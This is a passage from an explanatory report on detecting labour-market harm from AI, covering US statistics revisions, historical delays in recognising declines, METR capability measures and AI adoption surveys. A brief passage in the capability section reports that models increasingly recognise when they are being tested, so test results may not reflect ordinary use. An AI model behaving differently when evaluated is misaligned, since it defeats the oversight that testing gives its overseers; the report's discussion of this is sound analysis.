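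The revisions for 2024 and 2025 don't fit this explanation, since the economy was growing steadily. Baker's best guess is that immigration explains them, because employers may have included workers without legal status in their survey answers but left them out of their tax filings. Berger also notes that the main problem in the 2025 revision was firms giving different numbers to the survey and the tax system. He doesn't know which numbers are right, so the benchmark itself may be wrong.

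The preliminary benchmark also adds 87,000 jobs to information, or 3%, and 85,000 to finance, the two shrinking industries. If the errors built up evenly over the year to March 2026, about half of each revision falls within the year to September. The losses would then shrink to roughly 77,000 in information and 65,000 in finance, and the published figures would have overstated both by more than half. Both industries would still have lost jobs, but estimates of the damage from AI based on the first figures would have been much higher.

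The unemployment rate is a separate check because it comes from the household survey, which the benchmark doesn't affect. Berger notes that it rose only from 4.18% to 4.26% between March 2025 and March 2026.

### Fewer replies and smaller staffs

GAO reports that between 2015 and 2025 the household survey's response rate fell from 87% to 69%, and the employer survey's from 62% to 42%. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* finds that response rates to federal household surveys also fell, by 0.7 percentage points a year from 2000 to 2013 and by 2.5 points a year over the next decade. Even the response rate to the American Community Survey, which people are legally required to answer, fell from 95% in 2000 to 85% in 2023.

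Fewer survey replies make estimates less precise. The Bureau used to require enough precision for a one-month change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate to be statistically significant. In April 2025 it relaxed this to 0.3 points, which is about half a million people.

Low response can also bias an estimate if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Studies that GAO reviewed found little effect on the unemployment rate, even during the pandemic, though they did not cover the years after 2021. The Bureau has not published its assessments for the employer survey because it had trouble matching replies to tax records. Separately, outdated population figures left 2.9 million people, probably mostly recent immigrants, out of the 2024 estimates. This lowered the count of people in work but had little effect on the unemployment rate.

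Some official figures are missing or have been discontinued. The government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025, so the US will never have an unemployment rate for that month. As fewer employers replied to its monthly survey, the Bureau cut its target for the number of estimates from 25,450 to 22,900 and dropped some narrow industries, such as breakfast cereal manufacturing. The Daily Upside's *Is US Economic Data Getting Shakier* reports that in June 2025 the Bureau was also scaling back or suspending other data collection.

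For tracking the effects of AI, the end of the food insecurity survey matters much more than the loss of cereal makers from the tables. In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would stop this annual survey, which had tracked since the 1990s whether households could afford enough food. The department called it redundant, costly and politicised. But the survey measured hardship directly, and a replacement started now would have no earlier years for comparison.

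All 13 main statistical agencies have also lost staff since January 2025, six of them at least a third and two more than two-thirds, according to a mid-2026 review by the American Statistical Association summarised in *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies* (Crosby and Pierson, 2026). Only six had permanent heads in late July. In February 2025 the government abolished three committees of outside experts and data users that advised the Bureau, and GAO found that the Bureau had no plan to replace their advice.

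On 1 August 2025 President Trump fired the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, alleging manipulation after a large downward revision to the May and June job figures. MishTalk's *Hoot of the Day*, a blog post that draws on the Wall Street Journal, attributes the revision partly to late survey replies. All 14 specialists whom GAO interviewed agreed that the jobs report uses accepted statistical methods. The firing could still do harm if it makes officials reluctant to publish bad news or leads the public to disregard such news. In September 2026, 51% of US adults tended to trust federal statistics, according to the American Statistical Association, down from 55% in June 2025, though the difference could be due to chance.

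The agencies' own account is more positive, and the record supports much of it. NPR Illinois' *You can trust the jobs report, Labor Department workers urge public* (2025) describes Bureau employees telling the public that the data remain reliable. GAO found that the Bureau released every jobs report on schedule in the six fiscal years to September 2025 and met its goals for precision and revisions, though it loosened one of those goals during the pandemic. Twelve of the 14 specialists considered the data accurate enough for policy and business decisions. In February 2026 the Bureau began using current survey replies in its model of business openings and closures, which should reduce future revisions. It plans to let households answer online from 2027, though tight funding may delay this. Crosby and Pierson add that the disruption slowed in 2026, several agencies are hiring again, and most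 still publish regularly, with the National Center for Education Statistics the main exception.

### Britain and Denmark

Response fell much further in Britain, where by 2023 only about 17% of households in the Labour Force Survey were responding. As a result, the Office for National Statistics suspended the survey's estimates that October and didn't restore them until February 2024. In the meantime it estimated employment and unemployment from tax records and benefit claims. If the response rate of the US household survey kept falling at the pace of the past decade, it would take almost 30 years to reach 17%, although Britain's decline sped up sharply during the pandemic.

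Denmark depends much less on surveys to count jobs. Employers report each employee's pay and hours to the tax authority every month, and a personal identity number lets Statistics Denmark link these reports to records on education, family and health. Researchers have asked Danish workers whether they use AI chatbots and then followed their pay and hours in the registers. Beech finds that US federal data lack this link between AI use and pay and hours. The monthly job count comes out about seven weeks after the month ends, later than the US one, but it includes nearly every employee. The registers don't record whether someone without a job is looking for one, and information on the self-employed arrives much later.

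### What private data add and what they cost

American researchers who want fast, detailed data often get it from companies. Payroll processors have the job title, age and pay of millions of workers within days. Job sites have the previous day's job ads, and AI developers can see which tasks people give their systems. No federal source provides comparable data that quickly.

However, the companies did not collect these data to describe the country, so their samples, like ADP's, may be unrepresentative. This distorts trends little unless the bias changes over time. For example, if a payroll processor signs up many software firms one year, its figures may show a boom in programming jobs that never happened. Analysts can correct for this only by comparing the private sample with an official count, so private data would become less reliable if official statistics deteriorated.

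Job advertisements have the same weakness. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18% to 22% of online listings were "ghost" postings, which employers never intended to fill. If real advertisements fell from 80 to 70 over a year while ghost postings rose from 20 to 30, the total would stay at 100 and the fall in hiring would not show.

Outsiders often can't check for problems like these because companies usually keep their methods for collecting and cleaning the data secret. The companies may also have an interest in the result. Anthropic, for example, sells AI and also studies its effect on jobs. Its findings may still be right, but this interest is a good reason to want the underlying data open to other researchers. A company can also raise its prices, change its product or go out of business, which would end the series.

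Some people GAO interviewed wanted the Bureau to add private payroll data to its own estimates. Officials at the Bureau and the Census Bureau generally doubted that adding outside data directly would work, citing the cost, the testing it would need and differences in definitions. For job advertisements, a more open source already exists in the National Labor Exchange, run by an association of state workforce agencies and an employers' group. It collects listings daily from company websites and state job banks, and researchers can apply to use them. It misses jobs that people find through friends or internal promotion.

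## How late past declines were recognised

Even complete and prompt data help only if someone looks at the right figures and believes them. In four earlier declines, this took more than ten years: stagnant wages in industrialising Britain, the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, rising death rates among middle-aged white Americans, and worsening health in the Soviet Union. The economy grew through most of each decline, so these cases are closer than an ordinary recession to what AI might cause.

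### British wages during industrialisation

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but real wages (what wages could buy) rose by only 12%. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Real wages grew slightly faster than output until 1800, but didn't grow at all from 1800 to 1830, as the new machines spread.

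The labour share equals the real wage divided by output per worker, if both are measured in the same prices. Between 1780 and 1840, real wages rose 12% and output per worker rose 46%, so a labour share of 60% would have fallen to 46%. Allen's own estimates show a slightly smaller fall, from about 60% in the late 18th century to around half in the mid-19th. Over the same period, the share going to owners of capital rose from 20% to over 40%, partly at the expense of landowners.

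Allen argues that the new technology created a shortage of capital. Workers and equipment were poor substitutes for each other, so when each worker could use more equipment, the equipment became scarce and its owners' rate of return doubled. The owners saved and invested part of their profits. By the middle of the nineteenth century the stock of capital had caught up, and from 1840 to 1900 the real wage rose by 123% while output per worker rose by 90%. Population growth made the shortage worse, because the extra workers needed equipment too. When Allen removes population growth from his model, wages hardly lag behind output.

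Nobody could have seen these figures at the time. Even today, the British GDP estimates Allen uses cover only five years between 1760 and 1860, and he fills in the rest. Engels had to rely on what he saw and read, and wages were already starting to rise when his book appeared.

Economic historians still disagree about whether wages lagged behind output. Gregory Clark argues that wages grew faster and output more slowly than the standard figures say, which would make workers the main winners. Allen replies that Clark's own wage series also shows a pause, though a milder one. Nicholas Crafts accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages would buy, but finds that the labour share changed little. This can happen if the things workers make get cheaper relative to the things they buy. Suppose each weaver produces twice as much cloth and the price of cloth halves. The mill takes in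 the same money per weaver and can pay the same wage. The weaver's share of the mill's income is then unchanged, but the wage buys no more bread, and the gain goes to whoever buys the cloth.

Hunger and illness in childhood leave adults shorter, so army height records are a possible source of evidence where wage data are poor. The average height of British and American soldiers in the surviving samples fell during industrialisation, but *Sample-Selection Biases and the Historical Growth Pattern of Children* (Schneider, 2020) describes a dispute over whether the population got shorter. Many recruits were volunteers, and when civilian jobs improve, tall and healthy men have less reason to enlist. This lowers the average height in the army even if the population is no shorter. *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England* (Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport, 2020) avoided this problem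 by using an unbiased sample of men in Dorset in 1798–99, and found that they were about as tall as older recruits. That counts somewhat in favour of the army records, but one county in one year can't show a trend.

The death records are no clearer. *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* disputes an earlier claim that industrial towns had a mortality crisis between about 1830 and 1850. It accepts that deaths among young children rose, but finds the same rise in the countryside and attributes much of it to a more virulent form of scarlet fever.

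Some historians blame the wage stagnation on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. If they are right, repeal was a good remedy that came decades late, whereas Allen's explanation implies that wages would have recovered largely without it.

### Chinese imports and American factory towns

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million at the start of that year to about 14 million in 2007, and the monthly job count recorded the fall as it happened. But the national unemployment rate was 4.6% in 2007, about the same as in 2001. Factories had also been replacing workers with machines for decades, so it was easy to see the losses as a continuation of that trend.

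*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2012) looked at local labour markets instead. It measured how much imports from China had grown in the industries where each area's people worked at the start of the period, so a town that made furniture counted as much more exposed than one that made aircraft.

Comparing exposed towns with the rest could still mislead. If Americans start buying more furniture, for example, imports and local furniture jobs may rise together, making the harm from imports look smaller than it is. The three economists therefore measured how much other rich countries' imports from China had grown in the same industries. Growth shared by all these countries probably came from changes in China, such as cheaper production, rather than from changes in American demand. The economists used only this shared growth to estimate the effects.

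Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found that US areas more exposed to Chinese imports had higher unemployment and lower wages, and that more of their people stopped looking for work. They conservatively estimated that these imports explained a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Their working paper came out in 2012, more than ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization.

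Critics mostly question the national total. The method compares places, and turning that comparison into a national figure assumes that imports didn't affect the unexposed ones. Suppose an exposed town loses 500 jobs because of Chinese imports, while a similar unexposed town gains 200 because its factories can buy cheaper Chinese parts. The comparison gives a loss of 700 jobs, but the two towns together lost only 300. Trade economists who count the jobs that depend on exports and cheaper parts get a smaller national loss, and some find a net gain, though exposed towns can still lose jobs when the country as a whole gains them.

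Some help arrived before anyone had worked out the cause. Autor and colleagues found that payments for unemployment, disability, retirement and healthcare rose sharply in exposed areas. These were automatic responses of the kind Friedman recommended. They replaced part of people's lost income but didn't restore their jobs. The US didn't impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018, long after most of the losses.

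### Midlife deaths among white Americans

From 1979 to 1999 the death rate of white Americans aged 45 to 54 fell by nearly 2% a year, about as fast as in other rich countries. After that it rose by about half a percent a year among non-Hispanic whites, while it kept falling in those countries and among Hispanic Americans, as The American Prospect (2015) reports. After 15 years, a death rate rising by 0.5% a year is (1.005/0.98)^15 = 1.46 times as high as one falling by 2% a year from the same starting level.

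*Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans* (Case and Deaton, 2015) estimated that 96,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2013 if this group's death rate had stayed at its 1998 level, and about half a million fewer if it had kept falling as before.

Noise in the data does not explain why the rise in this group's death rate went unnoticed until 2015. Death certificates cover almost everyone, so the counts have no sampling error, only random variation in deaths. Roughly 100,000 people in this group died each year in the late 1990s, and the standard error of such a count is about its square root, or 316 deaths. If the rate rises by 0.5% instead of falling by 2%, there are 2,500 extra deaths in the first year, about eight standard errors. A bad flu winter could cause that many extra deaths in one year, but not for several years in a row.

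Others had already noticed that suicides and drug poisonings were rising in midlife, but according to Case and Deaton, they had overlooked that these deaths were numerous enough to raise the death rate from all causes. The problem was not visible in national life expectancy, which rose by about two years between 1998 and 2013. Finding it meant separating deaths by age and ethnic group, then comparing a group's death rate with its own past rate or with rates in other countries.

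The statistician Andrew Gelman soon objected that the average age within the 45-to-54 group had risen as the large baby-boom generation moved through it. Death rates in middle age rise by roughly 8% with each year of age, so if the group's average age rose by half a year, its death rate would rise by about 4% with no change in anyone's health. That would account for half of the total increase over the period, which was only about 8%. After adjusting for age, Gelman found that the death rate rose until about 2005 and then levelled off. The two economists replied that their main finding still held, because death rates in other rich countries had kept falling. Their argument is the stronger one, because a correction of 4% is small beside a gap of 46%, but the correction does show that "rising mortality" was partly the wrong description.

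A follow-up paper, *Mortality and morbidity in the 21st century* (Case and Deaton, 2017), found that the increase was among people with no more than a high school diploma. Case and Deaton called the deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide that contributed to it "deaths of despair". The name suggests that despair was the cause, but researchers still disagree about how much of the increase came from worsening lives, including the health effects of job loss, and how much from the supply of opioids. The federal government declared the opioid crisis a public health emergency in October 2017, about 18 years after the death rate had turned upwards.

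### Soviet deaths and the missing figures

Output per head in the Soviet Union grew by about 2% a year in the 1970s, about the same as in the United States. Brainerd notes in *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union* (2003) that household consumption was growing too, so neither measure gave much reason to suspect a decline. But male life expectancy had been falling since about 1965, and infant mortality had been rising since 1971. In 1974 the state statistical agency stopped publishing the infant mortality figures.

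A few outsiders noticed anyway, including the French scholar Emmanuel Todd, who predicted in a 1976 book that the Soviet Union would break up within ten to thirty years. It dissolved 15 years later. Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society* explains that he based his prediction on rising suicide and infant mortality rather than on output or military strength. One correct forecast is weak evidence for a method, since people made many predictions about the Soviet Union and we remember the ones that came true. However, infant mortality has since become a common variable in statistical models of state failure.

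Davis and Feshbach (1980), in *Rising infant mortality in the U.S.S.R. in the 1970's*, pieced together the missing numbers from scattered Soviet publications and found that infant mortality had risen by more than a third between 1970 and 1975. They also found that changes in who was having babies, such as younger mothers, more first births or more births in the poorer republics, explained little of the rise.

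Nick Eberstadt, writing in The New York Review of Books in February 1981, saw the figures as a sign that the whole system was wearing down. He noted that nearly every age group had a higher death rate in 1975 than in 1960. According to a letter to the magazine disputing his account, death rates over the 1970s alone had clearly risen only for infants and people aged 40 to 59. Both sides could cite real figures because the size of a decline depends on the starting year.

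In June 1981 Alexander Smirnov, a Soviet planning official, admitted that life expectancy had fallen slightly. *Soviet Union notes rise in its infant mortality*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that this was the first public admission of the fall. But Smirnov attributed the rise in infant deaths mainly to better record-keeping, especially in Central Asia. His explanation was plausible. If 30 babies in every 1,000 die but clinics record only 23 of them, complete records will raise the official rate by about 30% without any extra deaths. *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* (Anderson and Silver, 1986) found the evidence for a real increase weak for this reason.

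Archives opened after the Soviet collapse allow a better test. Moscow had kept nearly complete records for decades, so better registration could not have raised its infant mortality rate by much, yet a later version of Brainerd's study reports that the rate rose by 14% between 1971 and 1975. A Soviet medical article, *Infant mortality in the USSR* (1989), gives a rise of 37% for the whole country from 1972 to 1976 but 24% for towns, where records were probably better. An émigré writer using the name Maksudov had corrected for under-registration in the Asian republics and estimated a rise of 10% to 15%. The increase was therefore probably real, but much smaller than a third.

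The deaths of adult men were a clearer signal because they are much harder to miss than the death of a two-day-old baby, which a clinic might fail to register. The CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* (1982) put male life expectancy at 66 years in 1965 and 62 in 1980, and attributed almost all of the increase in adult deaths to heart disease.

The state hid the figures from the public and from foreign researchers but still had them itself, and its agencies kept filling in the forms that Brainerd later found in the archives. Even so, health's share of the national budget fell from 6.6% around 1965 to 5.2% in 1978, according to a Soviet official whom Eberstadt cites. Secrecy also delayed the search for causes. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* (Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2020) reports that alcohol statistics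 had been unavailable since the early 1930s, and that scientific study of the problem could develop only from the mid-1990s.

Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against alcohol in 1985, two months after coming to power. The next year the Soviet death rate fell from 10.6 to 9.5 per 1,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It Was 70 in 1970 but only 69 in 1986*. The government also resumed publishing infant mortality rates. In October 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *The World* reported the first official rates in 12 years, which were 24.7 per 1,000 births in 1970, 27.3 in 1980 and 26 in 1985.

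The improvement didn't last. The state abandoned the campaign, and then the Soviet Union collapsed. Cheap alcohol became available almost everywhere while people lost their jobs and savings. *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* puts male life expectancy at 57.4 years in 1994, the lowest on record. The premature death rate among Russian men rose by 68% in four years, from 1,113 to 1,875 per 100,000, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*.

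Deaths from alcohol poisoning tracked this crisis closely. They made up less than 2% of all deaths, but between 1984 and 2003 their yearly changes had a correlation of −0.95 with changes in male life expectancy, where −1 would be a perfect inverse match. Danilova and colleagues treat alcohol poisoning as a measure of how many people were drinking dangerously, and dangerous drinking killed many more through accidents and disease. Alcohol poisoning would have been a good coincident indicator but not a leading one, because life expectancy changed in the same year. During the slower decline of 1965 to 1984, the correlation was weaker, at −0.65.

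### Comparing the delays

The Russian crisis of the 1990s is a separate case in this comparison, because by then the data were public and the decline was steep.

| Decline | Start | Recognition | Lag in years | Major response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British wages | About 1800 | 1845 | 45 | Corn Law repeal, 1846 |
| US factory towns | 2001 | 2012 | 11 | Tariffs, 2018 |
| White midlife deaths | 1999 | 2015 | 16 | Opioid emergency, 2017 |
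| Soviet men's health | 1965 | 1981 | 16 | Anti-alcohol campaign, 1985 |
| Russian mortality crisis | About 1991 | 1994 | 3 | Alcohol controls, 2005 |

These dates involve judgement. People in furniture towns knew about the closures long before 2012, when strong evidence of the national pattern and its cause appeared. The responses were not always good, and recognition did not always prompt them.

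Slow publication explains little of the delay in the two American cases. Job counts came out monthly and death statistics within a couple of years, so instant publication might have cut only a year or two from delays of 11 and 16 years. In the factory towns, heavy local losses did not show up in the national average. For midlife deaths, the main problem was that hardly anyone was looking at that age and ethnic group. Governments could fix both problems fairly cheaply by routinely checking the figures for small groups, though checking many groups at once would produce more false alarms.

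Disputes about causes are harder to fix. Economists have far better data on industrial Britain than Engels did, but they still disagree about why wages stagnated and whether workers' share of income fell. A government that waited for agreement before acting would have waited more than 200 years. Better information was also not enough in the Soviet Union, where officials had the death statistics for about two decades before they acted firmly on them.

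The Russian crisis suggests that people recognise steep declines much sooner, though in this case most of the delay in responding came after recognition. In July 1994, about three years after the crisis began, two researchers published an article in the newspaper *Izvestia* showing how closely life expectancy followed drinking. The government didn't introduce its main controls on alcohol until 2005, by which time it saw deaths among working-age people as an obstacle to economic growth.

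All of these lags are partly a product of hindsight. Someone who saw the midlife death rate rise in 1999 couldn't have known that it would stay high, so some lag was unavoidable.

The choice of cases is a more serious limit. These declines are famous partly because they were recognised so late, so they can't show how often warnings fail. Historians write much less about declines that officials catch early. The surge in unemployment at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic was visible within weeks, and famine warnings have sometimes led to food arriving in time. The cases also leave out most false alarms, although the British case includes one. Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all expected real wages to stay flat under capitalism, but real wages more than doubled over the next 60 years.

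Researchers today also have much faster data and are already looking for harm from AI. The payroll study of young workers by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen appeared within a few years of ChatGPT's release, whereas the China study came out five years after its data ended. But economists still disagree about whether AI caused the fall in hiring that the payroll records show, so identifying causes has not sped up nearly as much as measuring changes. Most of this attention also goes to jobs, so if AI first harmed people in some other way, such as through their health, the early figures could go unexamined, as the midlife death rates did.

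## AI capability, adoption and forecasts as advance signals

Before anyone loses a job to AI, developers must build a system that can do the work, firms must start using it, and managers must decide they need fewer people. Researchers can measure the first two steps while payrolls and wages still look normal, so a capability test may give years of warning.

The drawback is that harm follows only if all the later steps happen too. Suppose a model learns to do most of a copywriter's tasks. Say there is a 70% chance that firms adopt it widely, a 50% chance that those firms then cut copywriters, and a 50% chance that those workers can't find comparable work. The chance of serious harm is then about 18% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5). It rises to 25% once firms have adopted the model widely and to 50% once they have cut copywriters, but an observer who waits until then has lost most of the lead time.

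### Choosing the alarms in advance

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for deciding which advances in AI should count as warnings. They named it after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. It starts from one event that people want to see coming, and then has three steps:

1. Experts name milestones on the way to the event. Interviewers ask them only about what they know first-hand, so a machine learning researcher describes the limits of current methods and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each limitation is a milestone.
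2. The experts draw a causal graph of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B.
3. They choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, or those that block the only route to something important.

One of their two examples is election manipulation. Researchers would first ask people who run online political campaigns what limits their influence. A plausible answer in 2021 was that bots were bad at conversation, so people noticed they were talking to software and stopped replying. Experts on language technology and on how language develops would then map the skills a convincing bot needs. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest sentiment analysis, or detecting the feelings a text expresses, as a possible canary.

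AI systems soon overcame the conversation bottleneck. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at influencing people. But this canary would have given little useful warning. Commercial software could already do sentiment analysis in 2021, and most of the other skills then arrived together because large language models learned them from the same training. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method needs a time lag between a canary and what follows it. The link to harm is also uncertain. Fluent bots make manipulation campaigns cheaper, but the campaigns may still change few votes, and researchers already disagreed in 2021 about whether they worked.

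This example was an illustration, so it isn't a failed forecast. The second example used real interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at economically useful tasks. But the two authors drew the graph themselves. One of their canaries was a way of representing concepts separately so that a system can recombine them, which they thought would underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI systems have since become very good at both, but it is hard to say whether or when this canary arrived. A canary for job losses should be easier to observe. One example would be an AI system that does a month of a real firm's bookkeeping without correction.

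Cremer and Whittlestone would rather monitor some false canaries than miss a real one. That is sensible if the response to an alarm is closer monitoring, which takes few resources. They also warn that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them sooner.

### How fast capabilities are improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the best-known capability measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on over a hundred software tasks. A simple version of the curve is

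p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the horizon. At t = h the chance is 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 essay by a METR employee, reports that AI time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The best model at the start of 2026 had a time horizon of about five hours, so the trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, the writer thought forecasts based on this trend were much too conservative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would turn five hours into 40 in a year.

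By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because a test that models have nearly mastered can't show how much more they can do. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that models can also increasingly tell when they are being tested, so their results may not show what they would do in ordinary use.

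The pace may also be rising because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Their main estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

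METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

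Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than twofold. Better models come partly from more computing power, which AI hasn't sped up, so the software side must be advancing two to three times as fast. Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two have equal weight, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that researchers are now sped up about tenfold, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff report informally. The estimate depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling progress would take about five times as much labour.

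If capabilities improve twice as fast, the lead time between a canary and the capability it warns of halves. Companies may also be slow to report that they have crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out in November, nearly four months later. Early that month, Anthropic said in a share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra thought, based on METR's findings, that the company had probably already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

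### Why a test score doesn't date a job loss

METR gives three reasons why a model with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do a day of somebody's job. It compares models with people new to a project, while most employees know their firm's history, customers and files. Its test tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons vary greatly between fields. Real work is also messier than a test, since it involves other people and often has no clear measure of success.

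The November update found this weakness in judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

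If a job has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all ten correctly only 35% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent. A firm would still need someone to find the mistakes. A benchmark score doesn't show how long that would take, which could be a few minutes or nearly as long as doing the work.

Even a reliable system may not reduce employment. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to translate a page, and the price per page falls by half. If customers then order twice as many pages, translators work as many hours as before. If they order only 50% more, hours fall by a quarter. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists five years later.

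### Why adoption surveys disagree

Adoption is closer to the harm, but estimates of it vary widely. SIEPR cites figures for 2026 that range from about 20% of US firms to over 80% of employees. The higher figure comes from a survey of executives. Jeffrey Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) explains that this survey estimates the share of the workforce at firms that have adopted AI. The figure therefore doesn't seem to measure personal use, and many of those workers may never use AI. Allen's paper, a Federal Reserve note, compares several measures from late 2025. The table adds an employment-weighted Census figure from The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

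| Survey | What the figure means | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Share of firms using AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Roughly, share of workers at firms using AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Share of workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey | Share of workers at firms using language models | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey | Share of workers at firms using any AI | 78% |

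Weighting explains much of the range in adoption rates, and very different rates can all be correct for the same economy. For example, an economy might have 99 firms of five people and one firm of 500. If 15 of the small firms and the large one use AI, the adoption rate is 16% of firms. Those 16 firms employ 575 of the 995 workers, so the rate weighted by employment is 58%. If a third of the people at those firms use AI themselves, 19% of all workers use it.

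The mix of firms in the sample matters for the same reason. US firms with at least 250 employees adopt AI most. They make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. The economist John Haltiwanger, who advises the Census Bureau, says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that adoption was 50% to 70% when his team adjusted the Census data to resemble the executive surveys' mix of firm sizes and industries.

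The wording of a survey question can affect measured AI adoption as much as a real change in use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". When it began asking about use in any business function, measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies. Based on the European pattern, the St. Louis Fed economists had expected about 34% for the US. They suspect that a list reminds people of uses that a general question misses.

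For early warning, measuring the trend in AI use reliably matters more than measuring its level exactly. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the Census figure rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the start of October 2026, or about 0.7 percentage points a month, with the new wording used throughout. Each round gets about 20,000 replies. If these were a simple random sample, a comparison of two rounds would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1.1 points, so the survey can pick up growth at this pace within two months. The main doubt is whether the firms that reply are representative, since the Bureau contacts 200,000 each round and only about a tenth respond.

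Short-term changes can also give false reassurance. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the survey's new wording, use had risen steadily in 2026 and reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees.

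So far, wider adoption has not brought more reports of job cuts. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds in which the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% of firms reported a decrease and 2.8% an increase. Two years later, the figures were 2.0% and 2.3%. The earlier answers look unreliable, because 5.4% of firms reported an effect when only about 5% said they used AI. Firms also can't report jobs lost at a competitor that closed.

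How much people use AI is probably a better signal than whether they use it at all. In late 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% did so daily. Haltiwanger finds more employment decreases among firms that reorganised heavily around AI, so it may be worth tracking the number of such firms separately.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies have records of how people use their systems, while surveys rely on what people report. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts use in each occupation into automation, where people hand over a whole task, and augmentation, where they work on it with the AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) combined this index with ADP's payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations with more automation, but it had no clear relationship with augmentation. This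 doesn't prove that automation caused the difference, but if the pattern holds, a rise in automation could be an early sign that an occupation's payrolls will fall.

Because the conversations are private, outsiders can't test whether the company has sorted them correctly. As with payroll processors, a changing mix of customers can also distort the trend. Suppose programmers hand over 70% of their tasks and writers 30%. If each group accounts for half of a company's use, its automation rate is 50%. If programmers grow to three-quarters of use, the rate rises to 60%, although nobody has changed how they work. One company's records also don't cover people who switch to a rival.

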